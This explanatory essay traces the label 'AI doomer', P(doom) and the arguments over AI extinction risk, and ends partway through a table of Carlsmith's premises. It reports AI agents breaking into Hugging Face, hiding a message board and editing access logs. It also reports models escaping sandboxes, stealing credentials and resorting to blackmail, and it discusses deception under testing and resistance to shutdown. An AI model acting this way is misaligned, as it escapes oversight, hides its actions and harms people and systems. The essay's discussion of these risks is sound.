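# Is "AI doomer" a fair name for critics of AI? Present harms, extinction risk and the people who warn of each

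## What does "AI doomer" mean, and where does the word come from?

"AI doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence may or will cause human extinction. Some people stretch it to cover anyone who objects to AI, including those with the quite different worry that AI is doing harm now.

One worry is about AI systems already in use. Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, asked an AI model that can read images to judge people's trustworthiness from photographs of their faces. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reports that racial bias often influenced the model's decisions. An employer who used such a model to screen applicants could reject some because of their race, and they might never find out why.

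The other worry is about systems that nobody has built yet. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the forecast *AI 2027*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or make it obsolete, within the next decade.

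Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Writers often don't distinguish between the two. TechTarget, for instance, uses "AGI" for a system with superhuman intelligence, which others would call superintelligence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* quotes his definition, which includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. If people lived on forever under machines that left them no say in anything, most writers on the subject would still call it an existential catastrophe.

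Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as fraud, biased decisions, worse work and surveillance. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by the blogger behind Internet of Bugs, adds sexual images of people made without their consent, court cases that chatbots invent, and errors in recognising faces and licence plates.

Two research fields study these problems. AI safety is the study of how to keep capable AI systems from causing accidents, misuse or loss of control. AI ethics is the study of fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Which term a speaker uses can show which faction they belong to. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) notes that one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety and another in terms of ethics or integrity. But the fields are broader than the factions, and a safety researcher may spend a whole career on accidents that could never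 kill more than a few people. It therefore helps to have separate names for the factions. The extinction-risk camp is the people whose main concern about AI is existential risk, and the present-harm camp is the people whose main concern is the harm AI does now.

### From peak oil to AI

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. Barry Popik, who compiles histories of American words and phrases, found it on an internet message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall for good. On 23 February 2005, a member posted a list of the board's best-known writers and invited others to grade them. An optimist expected no effects from peak oil, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought "its all over for the human race".

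Members were soon arguing about whether a doomer had to be a fatalist. In March 2005 one of them told another, who had called himself a doomer, that he must be a fighter, because nobody who believed all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. That August someone else started a thread on being a happy doomer. In 2007 the environmental writer Richard Heinberg defined doomers more soberly, as peak-oil activists who saw no hope of preserving modern civilisation in any recognisable form. Popik's examples show that by 2011 bloggers were also using the word for people who expected house prices to collapse.

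Younger internet users mostly met the word through a cartoon. In September 2018 someone on the message board 4chan posted a drawing of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had given up on life. He was called the Doomer, a play on "boomer". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that the world could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word to people who had never seen the cartoon. In climate politics it became an accusation. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked what he called doomism because, he argued, it leads to the same inaction as outright denial. In this usage, a climate doomer is someone who thinks it is too late to act and, by despairing, helps make that true.

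It is unclear who first applied the word to AI, but it became common around 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March of that year, and an open letter the same month called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Shortly afterwards, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that "AI Doomerism is becoming mainstream thanks to mass media". The forum essay *Some reasons to not say doomer* opens by saying that the word had become a common term for people who are pessimistic about AI. By 2025, *The Atlantic* could use the word in a headline without explaining it, as it did for Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025).

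Most people called AI doomers have not given up, although anyone who knows the word from climate politics would expect them to have.

### Plausible, probable, inevitable

The most careful definition comes from AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers who want future AI to turn out well. It separates three beliefs that can earn someone the name:

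- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers and policy analysts believe this, and so do heads of the companies that build the most capable systems. Some of those heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.
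- AI-caused extinction is highly probable, and still worth trying to prevent. Yudkowsky thinks so, as do others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation he founded.
- AI-caused extinction is inevitable, and there is no point in trying to prevent it. This is the climate sense of "doomer". AISafety.info calls it uncommon among people who worry about AI.

AISafety.info gives no count to support that last claim, and its team is close to the people it describes. The claim is still believable because, as the peak-oil poster argued in 2005, people who thought it hopeless to try to prevent a disaster would not write books asking governments to do so. Hostile writers sometimes suggest otherwise. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* says that people who think extinction very likely argue that there is no point in having children or planning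 much for the future. Even if some do argue that, it is a view about how to live under a threat, and someone could hold it and still campaign to remove the threat.

"Doomer" is also used loosely for any critic of AI. AISafety.info mentions people who use the word for the view that AI will doom artists to unemployment, and even for the view that AI is doomed to stay at a low level of capability. That last view is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, also used the word loosely when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some people take "doomer" to mean anyone gloomy about technology in general, which also fits badly because many in the extinction-risk camp are optimistic about most technology other than AI.

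Whether someone is a doomer depends on which meaning of the word is used. Yudkowsky is one if it means a person who believes extinction is plausible or probable, but not if it means a person who has given up. Judging by his argument, the Internet of Bugs blogger meets none of AISafety.info's three tests, because he objects to what AI is doing to people now, though he would still be a doomer in the loose sense. He sorts the public debate into Accelerationists (people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little restraint), Doomers, Cheerleaders and Skeptics, and puts himself with the Skeptics.

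Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, is harder to place. In 2024 he said his own impression was that the chance of catastrophe was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent after allowing for other people's opinions. He is at least near the people who think disaster probable if we go by his own impression, but he thinks it only plausible if we go by the adjusted figure.

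Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has proposed a finer scale, though his terms have not caught on. People who put the chance of doom below 2 percent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and anyone higher "AGI-grim". He has separate terms for what people want done about AGI, because their estimate of the risk doesn't determine the policy they favor. One person might think a 5 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to ban the technology, while another who says 30 percent keeps building it because they believe somebody less careful would otherwise. The word "doomer" doesn't distinguish the estimate from the policy.

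### P(doom)

His scale depends on P(doom), the term people in this debate use for a person's stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The P is the usual mathematical symbol for probability.

The earliest known use is in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people who try to reason more carefully, many of whom call themselves rationalists. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, asked why people had so consistently set p(doom) too high, and suspected that frightening the public was good marketing. He was not writing about AI in particular, and his examples were Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one half in his book *Our Final Century*. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke among rationalists in its early years. It reached newspapers in 2023, when Hinton and other well-known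 researchers began to give warnings.

Cosmos Institute compares P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. No such records exist for the end of humanity, so a P(doom) can only express how strongly someone expects it to happen. Such a number can still be meaningful, since people often bet on one-off events, but a bet needs clear terms, and people usually give a P(doom) without them.

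Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things "p(doom)" can mean. It can be the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also be the chance that we die soon after somebody builds AGI, assuming somebody does, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence, on the same assumption. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future, and that some people include nuclear war and climate change.

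The assumption alone can move the number a long way. Take someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 60 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it came. Asked for P(doom) on the assumption that superintelligence arrives, this person says 60 percent. Asked for the chance that superintelligence kills everyone this century, the same person multiplies the two figures:

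0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

and says 18 percent. On Bensinger's scale that is the difference between "alarmed" and "wary", and the person has not changed their mind about anything.

The meaning of "doom" is as unsettled as the date. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes between the death of billions of people, the extinction of everyone, and the loss of much of the future's value. A commenter on King's essay invented two people, Alice and Bob, to show how the word can cause confusion. Alice says her P(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will very likely lose control of its future to AI, but she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob also thinks that loss of control is very likely, but he takes "doom" to mean killing and says 5 percent. They come away believing that they disagree enormously, even though they agree about loss of control.

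People who give similar probabilities of doom may be predicting different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, puts the chance that civilisation will end by 2040 at 50 percent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also gave a figure of about 50 percent in 2023, but for the chance that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His figure has no calendar date, and it covers much more than a machine takeover, to which he gave only about 20 percent.

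### Do doomers call themselves doomers?

People called AI doomers mostly don't use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard of anyone in AI safety calling themselves a doomer. The same article says that people do sometimes describe themselves that way. The clearest case is Shapira, who calls himself an AI doomer and in March 2025 released an episode titled *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. Since Shapira is a podcaster and Kaplan was talking about people in the field, both claims may be right.

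Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a December 2025 newsletter post introducing an article of interviews with people in the extinction-risk camp, suggests that many of them would rather be called advocates for AI safety than doomsayers. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of the coalition began as "AI safety" advocates, but people with concerns smaller than human extinction then adopted the same term. Palladium calls this co-opting, which is partisan, since accidents and misuse are safety problems by any normal use of the word. But the broader use does leave the extinction-risk camp without a distinct name. At least one critic who writes "doomer" says that "AI safety" is now inaccurate and "doomer" is rude, and has offered to switch as soon as the doomers agree on another name.

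## Who calls whom a doomer, and why?

Few people call themselves doomers, so the name comes mostly from people who disagree with them. Investors, computer scientists, government officials and some left-wing critics of AI all use it. They all have a low opinion of the people they call doomers, but they give different explanations for why those people are wrong.

### Investors and scientists in 2023

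The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave one of the fullest early explanations in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He thought AI would improve nearly everything people care about, and that the alarm over it was a moral panic. He explained the panic with an old story about Prohibition in America. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling drink illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies, who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out.

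He replied to the believers that AI is a machine with no wants of its own, so it won't decide to kill anybody, and that nobody can test their claim. He also wrote that professional AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were paid to be doomers. Within months of the word becoming common, an influential investor was using it for ethicists, whose work has little to do with extinction.

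Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the danger was imaginary. That spring Yudkowsky had written in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. LeCun responded, in remarks quoted by Techdirt, that the rhetoric of AI doomers was ridiculous, dangerous and unethical. He compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion, with prophecies about "an omnipotent entity that doesn't actually exist".

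Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, tried to define the term precisely. By her definition, a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, wants to stop AI because of its godlike power, believes that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and asks frightened people for money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore what their proposals would cost. Weiss-Blatt required a person to meet every criterion. She judged that Yudkowsky did, as did Tristan Harris, who had earlier campaigned against social media.

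Her list is flawed because it makes being wrong part of the definition. A person with good evidence that AI might kill everyone could not be a doomer, so anyone who uses the word this way assumes the very point in dispute. The list does separate doomers from other critics of AI, though. In April 2023 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, asked whether he was a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over the world, but he feared that a flood of plausible misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt said that he wasn't one.

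### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* gives the fullest account of his posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* reports that his warning had over 150 million views.

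Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both men limited the claim to future systems. Hubinger wrote that current models do not threaten extinction, and Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure. Coxon feared a later system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. But he also made a more memorable comparison, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) that AI development didn't look very different from *Terminator*.

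When reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He was concerned about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. He told another reporter that there would always be something to stop the machines.

David Sacks had left the White House by then, but he co-chaired the president's science council and still had direct access to Trump. He also hosts the podcast *All-In* with three other investors. They spent much of that week's episode arguing that the alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated attempt to manipulate the public. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*, an article for the news site Axios, that the hosts linked the alleged psyop to the coming elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI,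 meaning models that anyone can download and run. Sacks blamed the alarm on his "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he portrayed as a well-funded network that included former Biden officials. He had built Trump's first AI policy on the premise that China, not catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. On that premise, a campaign to slow American companies down helps China, whatever its organisers intend.

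Over the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to pace their development. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slower pace. On Monday 14 September Trump replied with a series of posts on Truth Social. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In one post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He compared the uproar to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. The same day, Trump phoned in while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* hosts' conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking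 over.

Trump used the word "hoax" in these posts and remarks. "Doomer" was Sacks's word, and Axios also used it for Trump's targets in its headline. According to a CNN analysis, summarised in Greek by enikos.gr's *Ντόναλντ Τραμπ*, Trump often uses "hoax" for issues that conflict with his priorities, because a president has no duty to solve a fake problem. CNN also pointed to his long-standing dislike of regulation and to the pressure on AI shares after the warnings. These are reasons for him to want the warnings to be false, but they have no bearing on whether they are.

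Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Andreessen had argued three years earlier that company heads want regulation because it will protect them from competitors. Both men distrust the same executives, but their reasons are incompatible, because the same rules can't both bankrupt the big AI companies and make them richer.

Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that by Wednesday Sacks was suggesting someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation itself. Basu's article gives no evidence of coordination. Several other researchers announced departures at about the same time, but some of them had already left. Joe Benton, who announced his departure from Anthropic on Friday 11 September, had resigned two weeks before. Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind three weeks before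 he said so, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. The dates are consistent with a planned campaign, or with researchers speaking up because Coxon had suddenly made people listen.

An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the Trump administration was accelerationist, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those most worried about AI improving itself unchecked. TRT Haber reported in *Trump* that Vice President JD Vance doubted the motives of executives who asked for more oversight, and that some White House officials were privately uneasy about how little the dangers seemed to concern Trump.

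### Sankar's "doomsday cult"

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces and businesses. On 16 September, Fox News broadcast him describing the dominant culture in AI laboratories as "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He meant effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have settled on reducing existential risk. Sankar's accusation is almost the reverse of Trump's, because a hoax requires somebody who knows it is false, and Sankar thinks the researchers are sincere.

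Sankar set out his reasoning in an interview on 11 October, which CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) gives in full. He said Americans would be right to panic if Coxon's warning were a scientific finding, but he called it a "theological critique". Effective altruists have been thinking about AI doomsdays since the early 2000s, long before today's systems existed, so in his view the belief can't have come from studying them. He thinks many people in Silicon Valley have replaced religion with a machine god. He also complained that predictions of doom and predictions of utopia both leave people with no say, because in both the machine decides the future.

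The point about dates has some force, because anyone who has expected a disaster for twenty years is likely to take each new event as the start of it. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and some people came to this one late. Hinton gave his public warnings only after decades of research on the technology. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Sankar claims that the vast majority of America's AI researchers share the worldview of effective altruism, but the claim carries less weight because he gives no source for it.

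He also said that the "doomsdayers" had been wrong about everything, citing a warning that "ChatGPT 2.0" was too dangerous to release and a prediction that mass unemployment would have arrived by now. By "ChatGPT 2.0" he presumably meant GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Neither example was a forecast of extinction. OpenAI said it worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, and many people who forecast job losses have no opinion about human extinction. If those forecasts failed, that is a reason to be wary of the people who made them, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

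Sankar and Coxon even disagree about an event that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Coxon said they did it entirely of their own accord. Sankar said they did only what people had instructed them to do, because OpenAI had told them to succeed at a benchmark, set no limits on how, and left them with internet access. He would treat the agents as a defective product and hold the company liable. His account explains why they attacked, but some of their later actions are hard to describe as following instructions. The agents set up a hidden message board, tried to hack OpenAI's own networks and edited access logs to conceal what they were doing, according to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*.

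### The best case for the name

A better argument for the label than any of these is that it helps to have a name for a group whose members are closely connected. This argument doesn't assume that anyone is a liar or a cultist. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". The circle is small, and two of its most quoted members, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. When a news report cites three worried experts, they may have read the same essays, worked for the same organisations and taken grants from the same funders. A reader who doesn't know this will count them as independent sources.

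People inside the movement describe something similar. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the effective altruism forum, reports a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It says that among the most prominent organisations, making AGI go well is in practice all that matters.

The group also has money and access to lawmakers. In 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes his finding that at least two fellows appeared in photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI. In Britain, Alfour (2026) proudly reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, the campaign group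 ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. Much more money may follow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, estimates that shares pledged to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion if OpenAI and Anthropic went public above their latest valuations.

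The critics worry that a group like this could persuade governments to write laws for a danger that never comes. Whether or not the danger is real, such laws could delay useful products and protect large companies from small ones, and a permanent regulator would be hard to abolish. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, made this argument in September and urged lawmakers to separate what AI can demonstrably do from what "anxious futurists" imagine it might do someday.

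All of this is a good reason to name the group and ask who funds it, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. Its opponents are organised and have financial interests too, so if money discredits the group's forecasts, it also discredits theirs. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm-election operation with more than $100 million, which aims to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. Andreessen sits on the president's science council, and The New Republic reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.

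### People who had said nothing about extinction

The argument for the name works only if people use it for that group alone, but some of its best-known users apply it more widely. Sankar is the clearest case. In November 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that pessimism about AI was a way of raising funds. His example was a company telling investors that its technology would cause mass unemployment and that they should put money in or be ruined. La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA* explains "doomerism" as the belief that AI will bring mass unemployment or even extinction. Two months later, in Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, Sankar complained of a "doomerism narrative" from both Silicon Valley and Wall Street, which he contrasted with the job growth he saw on factory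 floors. A Wall Street analyst who expects layoffs is making a prediction about the labour market, and may well expect the companies that lay people off to prosper.

Townhall widened Sankar's target further by saying that he was describing "the emerging anti-AI movement", although the words it quotes are about effective altruists inside AI companies. Dislike of AI extends well beyond that group. In a poll that Sankar's CBS interviewer read to him, 45 percent of Americans wanted the government to restrict the use and development of AI.

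Campaigners for child safety have been given a similar label. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan article, uses "AI doomsayers" for the people behind Humans First, a campaign that seeks support among conservatives. It alleges that effective altruists fund the campaign, and that the meaning of "safety" can shift from child protection to the suppression of speech. Even if the article were right about the funders, a conservative who joined the campaign to protect children would not thereby have made any claim about extinction.

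Opponents of data centres are a less certain example. In August 2026 Trump called them "backwards and poor", which is a different insult from "doomer". A month later, at the *All-In* conference, he went straight from calling the warnings a hoax to saying that data centres were great and made people wealthy. His post about "all other things bad" was broad enough to cover any complaint. Yet his policy had treated the worries separately. By March he was accepting some regulation on child safety and rises in electricity prices, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes, but his September posts offered nothing comparable on extinction.

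Some hostile writers are also careful about the difference. The Townhall writer who stretched Sankar's words also lists fraud, deepfakes, privacy abuses and biased outputs as real risks that governments must address. The writer thinks existing law can deal with most of these problems, because fraud committed with AI is still fraud. A present-harm critic might find that complacent, but the disagreement is about remedies, and the writer doesn't accuse anyone of imagining the problem. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) made the same distinction in November. Its columnist allowed that the "doomsayers" might be wrong about the future, but pointed out that people were already struggling with the AI they had.

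Present-harm critics also use this vocabulary. On the day of Trump's posts, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applied it to the heads of AI companies, whose warnings she thought drew attention away from data centres and weapons. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with people protesting against data centres. The audience laughed at the question. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a science-fiction storyline that makes the companies' products sound more powerful. Wennerberg also calls the forecasters "prophets of doom", but he presumes that they mean what they say.

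The other side has its own insult, "denier", borrowed from the argument over climate change. Also on 14 September, *The Nation* published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). "Doomer" was still in use after the September quarrel. On 24 November, ai-monitor's *#keepcalm #doomster* (2026) linked to a German article whose headline described a renowned computer scientist harshly criticising "AI-Doomer" and naive young researchers.

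In December Liron Shapira, the self-described doomer, interviewed two Hollywood producers who had lost their jobs early in the spread of AI. He asked them about the layoffs and then, separately, for their P(doom). One of them, Sophie, said in Shapira's *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* that she thinks people will die because of AI, but it won't wipe out humanity.

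## What do the people called doomers believe?

Sophie expects AI to kill people but not to wipe out humanity. The extinction-risk camp thinks it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and most of its members reach that view by a similar argument. They argue that companies will build AI systems that can think and plan better than people. The goals of those systems won't reliably be the ones their makers intended. Systems with the wrong goals will gain power, because power is useful for almost any goal. By the time people notice, they won't be able to correct the mistake.

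Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that an AI might harm people without hating them, simply because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the paper while working at Open Philanthropy. It is one of the most careful versions of the argument that AI poses an existential risk, though critics have objected to every step.

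### Will anyone build such systems?

Carlsmith has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what they could do with more power. He doesn't require them to be better than people at everything.

Many others in the camp do expect superintelligence, through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Klainerman (2026), also a mathematician, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that nobody has come close to showing it. He accepts that some programs already improve parts of their own machinery, but he compares the problem with making self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years of trying, biologists can produce many of the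 components but can't get them to keep one another going. He also doubts that optimisation could have produced calculus or general relativity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the opposite view. He wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*. Outsiders can't check those results. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided over whether such a runaway process is possible.

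Klainerman's objection weakens forecasts of a sudden explosion more than it weakens Carlsmith's version of this step. A machine that never invents a new branch of physics might still be a better hacker than any human. Klainerman himself expects machines to outperform people at more and more of the tasks we treat as measures of intelligence.

### Why would their goals be wrong?

Developers adjust a language model again and again until its behaviour scores well on some measure. They don't write its goals line by line, and they can't directly see what it has learned to aim at. It may have learned to get a high score in a way they never wanted.

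Anthropic has deliberately produced small examples of this. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In later simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. In other simulations, models resorted to blackmail.

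One objection is that researchers designed these tests to bring out bad behaviour, and that developers who see it can train it away. Carlsmith thinks training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems before release.

The remaining worry is that a system may behave well because it is being tested. It would have to know that it was an AI and whether it was still in training, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this knowledge as a precondition for the argument. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but calls it a fairly specific behaviour, and he isn't sure how common it would be. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who is more pessimistic, wrote in September that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one.

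### Why would they want power?

Yann LeCun has made the best-known objection to this step. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI systems, which didn't evolve, won't have a drive to survive unless somebody builds one in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. AI safety researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power. Even among AI experts, only 21 percent of those in one survey had heard of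 the term, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. This might mean that the argument persuades people who hear it, or just that worried people go looking for it.

Russell's answer shows that LeCun's objection doesn't refute the argument, but LeCun is right that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. The robot has to know that it has an off switch and plan far enough ahead for the switch to affect its plans, and most software does neither. But companies are trying to build agents that plan ahead, because those are the useful ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to do well in a test. This is evidence that agents will use harmful means to reach a goal people gave them, but not that they want power in any lasting way.

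### Why couldn't people stop them?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object mainly to this last step. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predict that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. They think the danger depends on how much power people give a system. Even if a system has the wrong goals, its owner can restrict what it can access, monitor it and keep the ability to override it.

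Carlsmith partly agrees. He expects accidents that serve as warnings, and he thinks a frightening one could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban. People have held back from using technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and nobody has made a business of cloning humans.

He lists several ways this could still fail. If AI speeds up its own development, people will have little time to learn from each accident. If safe systems cost more or do less, careful companies will lose customers to careless ones. And a system that expects people to correct it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, thinks people have already begun handing power to AI. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly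 delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war.

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals and banks, which have regulators and a lot to lose, but less persuasive about AI companies. If Sankar is right that OpenAI set few limits on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the people who know most about these systems don't always restrict them.

Another question is how software would kill 8.3 billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a superintelligent system could trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answered that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions. Every step has to happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and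 the attempt will most likely fail. He said that if making a virus were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

People in the extinction-risk camp often reply that you can't predict the moves of a far better chess player, but you can predict that you will lose. That is fair if the machine is so much better, but it doesn't answer Xing's point that good ideas don't spare anyone the slow work in the laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more basic complaint that a claim nobody can test is closer to religion than to science.

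### Carlsmith's 5 percent

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. In April 2021, he published a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Two years later the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over the next few months or years.

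| Premise | Carlsmith's figure (2021) | Superforecasters' median (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems of the kind he describes | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
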